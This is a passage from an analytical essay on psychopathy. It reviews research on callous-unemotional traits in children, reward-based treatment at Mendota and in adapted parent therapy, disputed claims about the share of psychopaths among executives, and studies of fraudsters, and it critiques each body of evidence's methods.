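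A correlation of 0.59 leaves room for a lot of change. If scores follow a bell curve, about 38% of the children who start in the top tenth would still be there later, and about 7% of the other children would have moved into it. The share who remained would be about 20% with a correlation of 0.27 and 61% with a correlation of 0.84. These figures are estimates from the correlations, not counts of actual children, and some of the apparent change is error in the ratings. Still, a high score at age four raises the chance of a high score at six but doesn't make it likely.

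Longer-term studies of children also find a mixture of stability and change. *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms* describes research on children aged 7 to 12 with lasting conduct problems. Some had stable traits, some became more callous and some became less callous. Older and more troubled groups may change less. In *Stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in at-risk adolescents*, a study of young people in welfare and justice institutions, only a minority showed reliable change.

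### Punishment, distress and reward

If Blair is right that children who learn little from punishment also learn little from other people's distress, time-out and pointing out the victim's feelings should both fail with the same children. Suppose a boy hits his sister to get a toy. Time-out works only if he dislikes it, and telling him how upset she is works only if that bothers him. Otherwise he learns that hitting gets him the toy and leads only to a few dull minutes. Rewarding him for playing nicely avoids this problem because he only has to want the reward.

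Psychologists have proposed that children with callous-unemotional traits are in roughly this position, and that reward still works on them. *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. When parents of boys with conduct problems tried a standard training programme, those whose sons had the traits rated time-out as less effective than other parents did. All the parents rated rewards as effective, regardless of how callous the boy was. Another study found that children who were fearless at two tended to have more callous-unemotional traits at thirteen.

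Children with these traits are also worse at recognising fear and sadness in others, although Fleming and colleagues mention an experiment in which directing the children's gaze to the eyes temporarily made their recognition of fear normal. This resembles the brain-imaging study in which psychopathic offenders empathised more when asked to. Perhaps the children can notice distress but don't look for it unless prompted.

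The evidence about reward is less consistent. *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct*, a 2012 review, suggests that children with conduct problems and these traits are unusually sensitive to reward. *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, a study of 178 adolescents, 101 of whom had conduct disorder, linked more severe traits to a smaller difference between the brain's responses to reward and to punishment. That could mean a weak response to punishment or a weak response to reward. *The Impact of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Externalizing Tendencies on Neural Responsivity* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier findings as mixed.

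The parents' ratings are also limited because they measure only whether parents thought time-out was working. A mother who has tried it many times with a very difficult child may have good reasons for pessimism that are unrelated to how he learns.

### Mendota's points and privileges

Wisconsin's legislature set up the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in 1995 for boys whom the state's ordinary juvenile prisons could not control. According to *Cognitive Training for Very High Risk Incarcerated Adolescent Males*, about half of the boys there have killed someone or put a victim in hospital, and half became involved in crime before they were ten.

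According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, the theory behind the centre is that each sanction provokes more defiance, which brings a harsher sanction, until a boy has nothing left to lose by behaving badly. For example, a boy might swear at an officer and lose his recreation time, smash something in response and be locked in his room, then attack the next person who opens the door. Mendota's staff try to break this cycle with what they call decompression. When a boy becomes unruly, they tighten security but also give him more therapy, and they try to replace his hostility to authority with more ordinary relationships.

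The daily incentives come from the Today-Tomorrow Program. WisBusiness' *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center prepares for expansion, adjusts treatment techniques* reports that each boy has 60 points a day, which he keeps by avoiding bad behaviour, and that today's behaviour determines tomorrow's privileges. The privileges are small, such as pizza, internet radio and Pokémon cards, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The centre still punishes bad behaviour quickly and consistently, but the journalist Barbara Bradley Hagerty told Jefferson Public Radio in 2017 that it limits punishment and emphasises reward because these boys don't respond to punishment.

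The short delay may matter as much as the choice of reward. Early release in two years is a distant prize for someone like Mark, whereas he can have pizza tomorrow. A boy who has had a terrible day can start earning privileges again the next morning, so he always has something to lose. Staff award points for what they see him do, so he gains nothing by describing his remorse.

Mendota differs from an ordinary juvenile prison in other ways too. Boys have single rooms in units of about 15, instead of sharing rooms in units of 50. The centre has one psychologist for every 20 boys, compared with one for about 75 elsewhere. A psychiatric nurse manages it day to day. Any success could be due to these differences rather than to the points system.

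### What happened to the boys

Michael Caldwell, a psychologist at Mendota, led the main evaluations. In 2005 he and Gregory Van Rybroek compared 101 boys who had completed treatment with 147 who had stayed there only briefly, for assessment or stabilisation, before returning to a juvenile prison. Over an average of four and a half years after release, 23% of the treated boys and 44% of the others committed a violent offence.

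Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues (2006), in *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features*, studied boys with high scores on the youth version of the Psychopathy Checklist. They followed 56 treated boys and 85 others for two years. The others were more than twice as likely to reoffend violently but about as likely to reoffend overall, so the apparent benefit of treatment was confined to serious crime.

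The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center also reports, in a set of slides, that 139 boys in a comparison group committed 16 homicides, while the 101 treated boys committed none. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few boys committed most of the killings.

Selection is a more serious worry than chance, because staff decided which boys stayed at Mendota. They kept those who could not cope elsewhere and sent back those who seemed likely to benefit from ordinary services, which should have made the treated group look worse. But the 2005 study counted boys as treated only if staff had recommended their release. This probably excluded some of the boys who did badly at Mendota, while the comparison boys did not have to meet a similar condition. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age at first arrest and number of violent charges, but differences they hadn't measured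 could still have affected the results.

The groups also differed by race, which matters because the studies counted criminal charges, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. According to CrimeSolutions, 72% of the comparison boys in the 2006 study were African American, compared with 41% of the treated boys. If police charged Black boys more readily, that would make the treatment look more effective than it was. In the 2005 study, however, the treated group had the higher proportion of African Americans (59% against 37%) and still had fewer violent offences. Uneven policing is therefore unlikely to explain both results.

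Treatment seems to have saved money. *Are Violent Delinquents Worth Treating?* (Caldwell, Vitacco and Van Rybroek, 2006) matched 101 treated boys with 101 others and estimated a net saving of $43,375 per treated boy. The National Gang Center's *Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center* puts the return at $7.18 for every dollar spent. Together, these figures imply that treatment cost about $7,000 more per boy and saved about $50,000. The extra cost was low because treated boys left custody earlier. But the estimated savings depend on the same comparisons of reoffending, so they have the same selection problem.

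Good behaviour at Mendota was also a better guide to later behaviour than good behaviour in the Warkworth programme for sexual offenders. *Evidence of Treatment Progress and Therapeutic Outcomes Among Adolescents With Psychopathic Features* (Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues, 2007) examined daily staff ratings of 86 boys' behaviour. Boys with higher psychopathy scores behaved worse at first, but not by the end of treatment. The boys' final ratings predicted violence over the next four years, while their psychopathy scores on admission did not.

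### Coaching parents

Psychologists can try to change younger children by coaching their parents. In parent-child interaction therapy, a parent plays with the child while a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and gives advice through an earpiece. Parents first learn to praise, imitate and enjoy the child, then to give clear instructions and use time-out consistently.

Eva Kimonis and her colleagues adapted this therapy for children with callous-unemotional traits. Therapists explicitly coach parents to be warm and affectionate, and parents reward good behaviour with tokens as well as using time-out. Seven further sessions use role play, stories and rewards to teach the child to notice when someone is upset and respond kindly.

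Kimonis and colleagues first tried the adapted therapy on 23 Australian families with children aged three to six. Conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits fell and empathy rose, with effects of 0.7 to 2.0 standard deviations that lasted at least three months. But every family received the adapted therapy, so the trial couldn't show whether it was better than standard therapy, or how much the children would have improved without treatment.

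Fleming and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 families to standard or adapted therapy. During treatment both groups improved about equally. Over the next three months, children in the standard group got worse relative to those in the adapted group, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations on the main measures of conduct problems. Only one of these differences, in the number of problems, was statistically significant. From the start of the study to the last follow-up, the groups did not differ significantly on any measure.

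The results for families who completed treatment show a contrast between conduct and feeling:

| Three months after treatment | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved reliably less often | 71% | 88% |
| Had reliably fewer conduct problems | 53% | 88% |
| No diagnosis of conduct disorder or the milder oppositional defiant disorder | 69% | 62% |
| Reliably less callous and unemotional | 27% | 29% |
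| Reliably more affective empathy | 19% | 7% |

A "reliable" change is one too large to be explained by error in the questionnaire. Each group had only 17 families, so the 7% is a single child. The parents who gave the ratings knew which therapy they had received. The adapted group started with more empathy and fewer callous-unemotional traits, which left less room for improvement, although the main analysis adjusted for this.

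*Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* followed children through the adapted therapy and found similar results. Their callous-unemotional traits decreased, but their affective empathy did not significantly improve. Children who were also anxious improved faster on several measures but lost some of these gains after treatment ended.

### Changing conduct or changing feeling

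The trials support rewarding good conduct more strongly than trying to develop the missing feeling. Even when emotional training helps, it may not work by increasing empathy. Fleming and colleagues describe a trial of 195 children aged 6 to 16 in which Mark Dadds and others added training in recognising emotions to ordinary parent training. The addition reduced conduct problems among children with high callous-unemotional traits, but improvements in emotion recognition or affective empathy did not explain the reduction.

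Scores for callous-unemotional traits fall in many studies, though this does not necessarily mean that children are developing more feeling. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes a trial with 66 families in which parent training at home reduced children's psychopathy scores by 0.95 standard deviations, and the reduction was still 0.89 after 20 months. Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues (2012) report in *Treatment-Related Changes in Psychopathy Features and Behavior in Adolescent Offenders* that boys at Mendota rated themselves as less callous over the course of treatment, and that changes in these ratings predicted better behaviour.

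But a mother asked whether her son feels guilty may judge partly by whether he still hits his sister. If he stops because he wants tokens, his callousness score may improve along with his behaviour. The Mendota boys rated themselves in an institution that was rewarding them for improvement. Neither result is strong evidence that the children felt more.

It is too early to give up on developing these children's feelings for others, especially in the youngest. *Psychopathy to Altruism* describes a study of 561 children adopted within days of birth. Those with a higher inherited risk, judged from their biological mothers, tended to be more callous at 27 months, but not if their adoptive mothers gave them plenty of praise and other positive reinforcement. Easier children may attract more praise, so the praise may not have caused the difference. Still, warmth and reward might reduce callousness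 itself over several years, which a trial with three months of follow-up would miss.

Behavior that depends on rewards could also get worse when the rewards stop, much as players in repeated games can safely defect in the last round. The Mendota results are encouraging because the treated boys were less violent for years after the points stopped. They may have learned to control their tempers, found that ordinary life had its own rewards, or come to care more about other people. We can't tell from the studies which explanation is right.

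These findings also do not show that reward works better for children with callous-unemotional traits than for other children. Many children respond well to praise and badly to harsh punishment. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to randomly assign children with and without the traits to programmes that differ only in how much they use reward and punishment.

### Whether to label a child

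In 2007, Caldwell and colleagues acknowledged serious concerns about labelling a child or adolescent a psychopath. The DSM-5 refers more mildly to "limited" emotions, but Wisconsin Public Radio still described Mendota's programme as a treatment for psychopaths.

The main reasons for identifying the traits are practical. Children who have them tend to start misbehaving earlier, behave more aggressively and finish standard treatment with more problems than other children with conduct disorder. A clinician who knows a child has the traits can offer more intensive help and tell parents not to rely on time-out. A label may also help exhausted parents understand why methods that worked with their other children have failed.

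The callous-unemotional label can outlast the behaviour it describes, which is an argument against using it. Many children who score high on these traits will not continue to do so, and parents may disagree about the same child. Some children seem cold for reasons that call for sympathy. Researchers distinguish a primary type, with little anxiety, from a secondary type, with more anxiety and a history of more abuse. A parent told that her son lacks empathy may also decide that affection is wasted on him, although a lack of parental warmth seems to make these children worse.

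Kimonis and colleagues say that calling these characteristics "traits" doesn't mean they are permanent. A clinician can therefore describe the child's present behaviour, recommend treatment and assess him again later. Using the score to decide his future is harder to defend. Among the 86 boys at Mendota, psychopathy scores from admission did not predict who would be violent after treatment. The boys were probably too alike for this to show that such scores are useless in general, but a judge deciding which of them to keep locked up would have done better to look at their behaviour by the end of treatment than at their scores.

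## Claims about psychopaths in companies

Companies keep records of conduct too, such as annual appraisals and ratings by colleagues, but they very rarely assess anyone for psychopathy. Newspapers have nonetheless reported that 4%, 10% or 20% of executives or bankers are psychopaths. The 4% figure comes from eight people, and the 10% figure isn't based on any study. The 20% figure became famous partly through a paper that its journal later withdrew.

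### Eight people in seven companies

At a Canadian police conference in 2002, Hare answered a journalist's question by saying that not all psychopaths are in prison and that "some are in the Boardroom". Media around the world picked up the remark within days. There was hardly any research on executives at the time. Babiak, Neumann and Hare later supplied some in *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010).

Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven companies in the United States, scored 203 of their employees on the PCL-R. The companies had chosen these people for management development programmes, which train employees thought to have potential. Babiak interviewed them, watched them at work, and talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. He left out the items on revoked release and criminal versatility, which didn't apply, and scaled up the scores from the other 18 items to make up for the omission.

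The average score was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders, and 80% of the participants scored 3 or less. But eight people (3.9%) scored 30 or more. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.0% to 7.6%, or 4 to 15 people in a group of this size.

That interval allows only for chance variation in random sampling. The companies picked the 203 participants and may have favoured people who present themselves well, so the rate among their other employees could be much lower. The rate also isn't specific to executives, because only 21 participants were chief executives, company presidents or division presidents, and 45 didn't manage anyone.

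The corporate group seemed to contain more high scorers than the general public. When the researchers converted the scores to the scale of the checklist's screening version, 5.9% of the corporate group reached the level for possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of a community sample. Yet the average corporate score was slightly lower than the community average. The conversion was rough, and different people had rated the two groups, so some of the difference in high scorers may be due to the method.

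Babiak was the only rater, so nobody can check how closely another rater would have agreed with him. Oddly, eight people scored 30 or more and only one scored from 25 to 29, although one would expect moderately high scores to be more common than extreme ones. The average correlation between items was 0.59. The researchers offer this as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that Babiak tended to score every item high once he had decided someone was a psychopath.

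Some items must have been hard to score. With two items missing, someone needs 27 of the remaining 36 points to reach the equivalent of 30. Factor 1 provides at most 16, so at least 11 must come from items such as impulsivity, juvenile delinquency and many short marriages. A consultant can ask about these, but has fewer ways to check the answers than a prison psychologist with a criminal file.

### Good talkers with poor appraisals

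The companies had their own ratings of about 140 participants. Five to ten colleagues had rated each participant's skills, and in most cases the immediate boss had written a performance appraisal.

| Company's rating | Correlation with PCL-R score |
|---|---|
| Communication | 0.33 |
| Strategic thinking | 0.30 |
| Creativity and innovation | 0.27 |
| Leadership skills | 0.04 |
| Performance appraisal | −0.41 |
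| Management style | −0.49 |
| Being a team player | −0.71 |

Babiak and his co-authors conclude that psychopathy is associated more with style than with substance. This is probably the paper's most useful finding, but it has several weaknesses.

Because 80% of the participants scored 3 or less, the correlations mostly compare people who have few psychopathic traits with people who have almost none. Compared with everyone else, the nine people who scored 25 or more did better on communication but worse on all the other ratings, including creativity and strategic thinking.

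The two sets of ratings weren't fully independent either. Babiak had talked to the participants' bosses and colleagues before scoring the checklist. A colleague who told him that a manager took credit for other people's work may also have rated that manager a poor team player. Some of the correlation of −0.71 may therefore come from counting one opinion twice.

The way the companies chose people could also have produced part of the pattern. A company may put someone on a development programme because he performs well or because he presents himself well. A poor performer who was chosen probably presented himself well. Among those chosen, people who presented themselves well would then tend to perform worse than the others, even if the two qualities were unrelated in the whole workforce.

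The paper also states that most of the high scorers held high-ranking executive positions, but its figures don't really support this. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents and two were directors, so 44% had reached the level of director, compared with 56% of the whole sample. The correlation between psychopathy and rank was 0.02. *Workplace psychopathy* (Fradera, 2013), a digest of a research review, nevertheless reports that high scorers tended to have higher positions.

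### "One in ten on Wall Street"

Language Log's *Bible Science stories, revisited* traces the history of the 10% figure. In early 2012 the journalist Sherree DeCovny wrote in CFA Magazine, a publication for investment professionals, that Hare's studies had found that 10% of people in financial services were psychopaths. She had heard this from Christopher Bayer, a psychologist who treats Wall Street workers. The Huffington Post ran the claim under a headline that attributed it to "researchers", and The Week repeated it. In May, a New York Times opinion piece by William Deresiewicz opened with the figure and credited it to "a recent study".

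By then John Grohol, the editor of the website Psych Central, had asked Hare about the figure. Hare replied that it "did not come from me or my colleagues", and that even the 4% from the seven companies could not be generalised to other managers, chief executives or the finance industry. The New York Times published a correction four days after the article, and another outlet withdrew the claim in Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath*.

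Hare's answer shows that the figure is unsupported, not that it is too high. No study in this chain of articles had measured psychopathy in a representative sample of Wall Street employees.

### "One in five executives"

In September 2016, Katarina Fritzon of Bond University in Australia and her graduate student Nathan Brooks published a review suggesting that as many as one in five corporate executives had the hallmarks of a psychopath. The journal retracted it in June 2017.

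Retraction Watch explains that a doctoral student at another university had noticed sentences in the paper that resembled a passage in her own dissertation. Fritzon had been examining that dissertation while also reading a draft of Brooks's. She said that pages from the two documents had got mixed up, and that she had paraphrased the other student thinking she was paraphrasing Brooks. She apologised, and said that Brooks had done nothing wrong. She and Brooks rewrote or removed the passages and resubmitted the paper.

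According to Fritzon, the borrowed passage described an existing theory. Removing it would not have changed the estimate, so the retraction is not evidence that the estimate was wrong. Republishing the paper with new wording would not have made the estimate right either.

According to Ethical Systems' *Are Jerks More Likely to Have Workplace Power?*, 21% of the executives in the research had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits, a rate supposedly comparable to that of a prison population. But the PCL-R manual gives a lower rate, 15.7%, for male prisoners. If the two thresholds were equivalent, psychopathy would be more common among executives than among convicted criminals. It is much more likely that the threshold for executives was lower.

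### Becoming a leader and leading well

Counting psychopaths in management doesn't show whether psychopathic traits help people become managers, since firms might employ many psychopaths at every level. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found that people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and led slightly less effectively. Both correlations were weak. If "weak" means about 0.1, only 53% of people above the median on psychopathic traits would also score above the median on measures of becoming a leader. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

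The clearest result was a moderate negative correlation between psychopathy and transformational leadership, which means inspiring subordinates and helping them develop. Landay and Harms put this more bluntly for a general audience, saying that employees "really, really disliked" psychopathic leaders.

These averages combine different results for men and women. Men with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective. Women with more of these traits were less effective and no more likely to lead. Landay and Harms think people reward men for behaviour that they punish in women. That would explain the results well if effectiveness was measured mostly by other people's ratings. But the traits might actually affect men's and women's leadership differently, and ratings alone can't rule this out.

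There was also slight evidence that moderate psychopathic traits are better for leadership than very low or very high ones. Landay and Harms suggest that a leader with some boldness can make difficult decisions when others are too afraid to act.

### Returns at hedge funds

Charm can sway a boss more easily than it can improve investment returns. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner coded the nonverbal behaviour of 101 hedge fund managers in videotaped interviews for signs of psychopathy and related traits, then compared the results with ten years of returns.

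The managers' average return from 2005 to 2015 was 7.27%, and those high on psychopathy returned 0.88 percentage points less, according to Fortune (2017), which mistakenly calls them "psychotic", a different condition. If these are yearly returns, $100,000 would have grown to about $202,000 with an average manager and $186,000 with a high scorer. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), the clients were mostly institutions such as insurers and pension funds. They presumably made more checks than a pensioner would but still gave these managers their money.

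The study's main weakness is its measure of psychopathy. Coders watching a fund manager may be no more accurate than the students who watched clips of prisoners in Florida, so the study shows how managers who looked psychopathic to the coders performed. This isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because random coding errors would usually hide a real difference rather than create one. But one sample of 101 managers is not much evidence, and differences in the kinds of funds they ran could have affected the result.

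The findings don't support the idea that ruthlessness makes people better investors. Ten Brinke told Financial Advisor that more psychopathic people tend to talk well and deliver less. The companies Babiak studied had a similar view of their more psychopathic employees.

### Asking employees about their bosses

Few companies will let a psychologist assess their managers, so some researchers ask employees instead. The management researcher Clive Boddy used a questionnaire based on the Factor 1 items of the PCL-R. In one survey, employees who saw more psychopathic traits in their managers also thought their company was less socially responsible and less committed to its staff. Boddy's 2011 book on corporate psychopaths is subtitled *Organizational Destroyers*.

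The same employee answered both sets of questions, which is a problem. Someone who has just missed a promotion may describe his boss as heartless and his company as uncaring even if neither is. Fradera points out that much of the research on psychopathy at work has this flaw, and that it can exaggerate the link.

Hare objected that Boddy's scale doesn't measure psychopathy, because it leaves out the impulsive and antisocial traits of Factor 2. He also argued that it can't distinguish psychopaths from narcissists or from people who are just calculating and manipulative. Hare earns royalties from the PCL-R and helped to write a competing workplace scale, the B-Scan 360, but his objection is reasonable. His objection matters somewhat less for the question of trust, since Factor 1 contains the items on lack of guilt and empathy. A more basic problem is that employees, like PCL-R raters, can only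 infer whether someone feels guilty.

A better design is to ask one person about an employee's personality and another about that employee's performance. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* describes a questionnaire that would allow this, with one version for employees to describe themselves and one for others to describe them. It covers boldness, meanness and disinhibition, the three traits in the triarchic model.

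*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025), the largest recent analysis, pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people. People with more psychopathic traits did their core tasks less well, helped less with work beyond those tasks, and engaged in more counterproductive behaviour, such as sabotage and bullying. Roth and Klehe call these effects substantial. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues) had found only weak effects in studies published up to 2011.

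*Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) attributes these effects mostly to secondary psychopathy, which covers impulsiveness and hostility. The colder, more calculating traits of primary psychopathy mattered less. Impulsive conduct was also the better predictor in the research on reoffending. An employer would probably have more day-to-day trouble with Mark than with Daniel. But poor appraisals, like convictions, record only what somebody noticed, so Daniel might get good appraisals for years while stealing from the firm's customers.

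### Successful psychopathy and boldness

Psychologists use the term "successful psychopath", which *Working With a Psychopath* defines as someone who has psychopathic traits but has avoided consequences such as arrest and achieved something desirable, such as a good job. Whether someone meets this definition depends partly on timing. Daniel would have met it for most of the decade before the police caught him.

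*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* tests three explanations of why some psychopaths succeed, using two samples of leaders and their subordinates. The first, the differential-severity model, is that successful psychopaths have the same traits as those in prison but in a milder form. The second, the moderated-expression model, is that something else, such as intelligence or a good education, keeps the traits from causing trouble. The third, the differential-configuration model, is that successful psychopaths have a different mixture of traits, for example more boldness and less impulsiveness. More than one explanation can apply to the same person, since a clever person may also have mild traits.

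Of the psychopathic traits, boldness has the best claim to be useful. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues surveyed 3,388 people online for *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (2014). People with more psychopathic traits, especially fearless dominance (boldness), were more likely to hold leadership or management positions. The association was moderate and may run in both directions, because a few years in charge could make people more confident.

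Boldness alone doesn't seem to be enough for good job performance. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly?*, Kranefeld and Blickle studied 477 employees and their coworkers. The relationship between boldness and job performance depended on political skill, which is roughly the ability to understand and influence people at work. Meanness looks less useful. PsyPost reports another study by Iris Kranefeld, in which teams performed worse under leaders who were both mean and powerful.

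Bold people can still feel guilt, so the case for boldness doesn't justify hiring people who lack guilt. If boldness explains why "successful psychopaths" succeed, we can learn little from their success about whether a company can trust someone without moral emotions.

### How a firm can reward impressions

*In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) describes a theory that psychopathic traits can look like the qualities companies want in a leader. In examples from Babiak and colleagues, an executive may mistake grandiosity for confidence or a lack of realistic goals for vision, and someone who feels nothing about dismissing 200 people can seem admirably tough.

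These mistakes would do less harm if companies relied on what people had done. In Babiak's sample, people with higher psychopathy scores got worse appraisals but were no less likely to be on the list of "high potential" employees. The researchers think charm counted for more than performance. They also think that once executives have decided by "gut feel" that someone is a future leader, bad reviews rarely change their minds. There were too few high scorers to establish this. Still, some people with very high scores were on the list even though the companies had their poor appraisals on file.

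Fast promotion makes it easier for a manager to escape his record. Suppose a new factory manager halves spending on maintenance. Profits rise immediately, and the machines start breaking down three years later. If the company promotes him after 18 months, he gets the credit for the profits and his successor has to explain the breakdowns. Moving to another company has the same effect. In repeated games, cheating stops benefiting the cheater when the partner can respond, but a manager who changes jobs every two years keeps working with people who have never dealt with him before.

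The new employer could ask the old one about him, but a company that fears a lawsuit may confirm only his job title and dates of employment. Two of the high scorers in Babiak's sample did take legal action after their employers put them on probation. The old employer may also have no complaints on file, because employees tend to find another job rather than report an abusive boss (Medical Xpress, 2018).

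It is also hard to say who is responsible for most results in a large company. A product may sell well because of its manager, her predecessor or a competitor's mistake, and the person who tells the best story about it may get the credit. Hedge funds are unusual in that every manager's returns are measured, and even there clients kept paying managers whose returns were below average.

The claim that firms with fast promotion end up with more psychopathic managers rests mostly on reasoning from incentives. Research has generally compared people within companies rather than companies with each other, so nobody has shown that the claim is true.

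The remedies are fairly cheap and don't require anyone to diagnose psychopathy, which matters because a screening test would mostly flag the wrong applicants. A company can wait for the long-term results of a manager's decisions before promoting him, and ask people who resigned from his department why they left. Landay recommends asking a manager's subordinates and peers about him instead of relying on quarterly figures. In the companies Babiak studied, participants usually chose their own raters, and it would be better if somebody else chose them. The main drawback is delay, since some good managers will leave for a competitor that promotes them sooner.

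## Fraudsters and white-collar offenders

A manager who prepares the figures can deceive his company even if it waits years to see how his decisions turn out. Organisations routinely rely on other people's reports and checks. A bank customer doesn't investigate the clerk who handles her savings, because she assumes the bank did so before hiring him. The bank may rely on his licence, and the regulator that licensed him may rely on accounts signed by an auditor. Each check saves other people from making their own, but someone who deceives whoever makes the first check can then pass for honest with everyone who relies on it.

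The American financier Bernard Madoff sent his clients statements showing nearly $65 billion, most of which didn't exist. Regulators had examined his firm several times without finding the fraud, and some investors took this as a sign that his business was sound. Daniel had to win each pensioner's trust himself. If he had worked at a licensed investment firm, clients would have trusted him largely because of the firm's name, and his clean record would have helped him get the job.

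### Pressure, opportunity and excuses

In the early 1950s, the American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed prisoners who had taken jobs in good faith and later stolen from their employers. His work led to the fraud triangle, a model that auditors still use. In this model, a trusted person commits fraud when three things coincide. He is under pressure, for example from a debt he is ashamed of. He has an opportunity, such as sole control of a bank account. And he has a rationalisation, an excuse that lets him keep thinking of himself as honest. A bookkeeper with gambling debts might tell herself that she is only borrowing the money.

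Some evidence supports the first two sides of the triangle. *A Case Control Study*, which compares white-collar defendants with people charged with other non-violent thefts, describes earlier research in which most embezzlers had junior jobs and blamed personal debt. The largest recent source is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) of frauds people committed against their employers. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which produced 2,402 usable cases.

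In these cases, 29% of the fraudsters had shown signs of financial difficulties, and 39% had lived beyond their means. The second figure is ambiguous because some of them may have been spending money they had already stolen. The examiners also named the main weakness that had allowed the fraud: 33% chose a lack of controls, 19% chose someone overriding the controls, and 18% chose a lack of management review.

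Rationalisation is harder to observe. If its purpose is to quiet guilt, someone who feels no guilt shouldn't need it. Daniel would need only a reason to want the money and a chance to take it, whereas the bookkeeper, even with a debt and access to the account, would also need a way to justify the theft to herself. Ethics training might then deter her, by making that justification harder to believe, but have no effect on him.

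One problem with this argument is that people who score high on psychopathy seem to make a lot of excuses. The PCL-R includes an item for failing to accept responsibility, and the PPI-R has a scale for blaming others and justifying one's own wrongdoing. Harrison and colleagues (2018) also linked psychopathy to a greater willingness to rationalise fraud. Perhaps high scorers make excuses to victims, bosses and judges without needing to believe them. To test this, researchers would have to know what a fraudster told himself before the fraud, but they usually meet him afterwards, when he has had time to prepare an account for the court.

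### Six chief executives

If lack of guilt makes people commit fraud, the executives behind the biggest corporate scandals seem worth testing for it. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* summarises a study by Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring, who applied the PCL-R to six of them: Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, Calisto Tanzi of Parmalat and Thomas Middelhoff of Arcandor. Courts had convicted all of them except Fuld. The collapse of his bank in 2008 doesn't make him a fraudster, so grouping him with the other five is questionable.

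All six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. The researchers also found Machiavellian tendencies, meaning a calculating readiness to manipulate people, in all six, and strong narcissistic traits in two. They found no sign of such behaviour in childhood or adolescence, and it seemed confined to the men's work. According to WU Vienna, this rules out a personality disorder.

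A score above average but below the threshold doesn't rule out a lack of guilt. That range is wide, since the corporate employees whom Babiak assessed averaged only 3.6 and the usual cut-offs are 25 and 30. It is also hard for anyone with an orderly life to get a high total on the checklist. Suppose an executive gets the maximum of 16 on Factor 1, but behaved well as a boy and as a teenager, has never broken the conditions of a release, has realistic goals, plans ahead and keeps his temper. He scores 0 on six items, so his total can't exceed 28, which is below Hare's cut-off of 30, even if he has never felt guilty.

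Ratings made after a scandal could also be too high. The biographies, court papers and press coverage that a rater works from were written by people who knew about the scandal, and the rater usually knows about it too. A journalist might call a chief executive visionary for a speech before the company collapses, and grandiose for the same speech afterwards. If hindsight raised the six men's scores and they still fell below the threshold, the case against calling them psychopaths is a little stronger.

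Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about similar men. Fortune (2023) reports that Clive Boddy, who studied employees' ratings of their managers, compared Madoff's documented behaviour with two lists of psychopathic traits and found a very close match. Boddy also mentions Ebbers, whom Stahl and his co-authors put below the threshold. *Unethical 20th century business leaders* applies a similar method to Robert Maxwell, the British media owner whose companies' pension funds were found after his death to be missing hundreds of millions of pounds. The paper selected executives whom people had already nominated as possible corporate psychopaths.

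Psychopathic traits are unsurprising in people chosen because they seemed psychopathic. A fairer test would mix the disgraced executives with others whose companies never had a scandal. Raters who didn't recognise the names would score them all, using only interviews and documents from before each scandal.

### Comparing convicted offenders

Studies of convicted offenders can at least include more people and question them directly. *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders* (Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker, 2012) compared three groups in an American minimum-security federal prison: 39 people who had committed only white-collar crimes such as fraud, tax evasion and bribery; 88 white-collar offenders who had also committed other kinds of crime; and 86 people convicted of other offences. The groups were similar in age and ethnicity. All participants completed the PPI-R and an 80-item questionnaire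 on criminal thinking, which measures attitudes that support a life of crime.

The three groups did not differ significantly on fearless dominance, self-centred impulsivity, coldheartedness or the total PPI-R score. Both white-collar groups scored higher than the non-white-collar group on social potency, the belief that one can influence other people. The mixed offenders also scored higher than the non-white-collar group on a scale for selfish and ruthless dealings with others. The clearest difference was in social confidence rather than coldness, although later writers have cited the study as evidence that white-collar offenders have psychopathic traits.

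Criminal thinking was lowest in the purely white-collar group. These offenders were less inclined than either of the other groups to justify crime, and less inclined than the mixed offenders to deny its harm. This fits poorly with the fraud triangle, which implies that fraudsters justify what they do. But the questionnaire covers crime in general, and someone who thinks of his fraud as creative accounting may sincerely condemn burglary.

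The tests did little to distinguish the two white-collar groups. A statistical model using the questionnaire scores classified 91 of the 127 white-collar offenders correctly, but labeling all of them mixed offenders would have been correct for 88.

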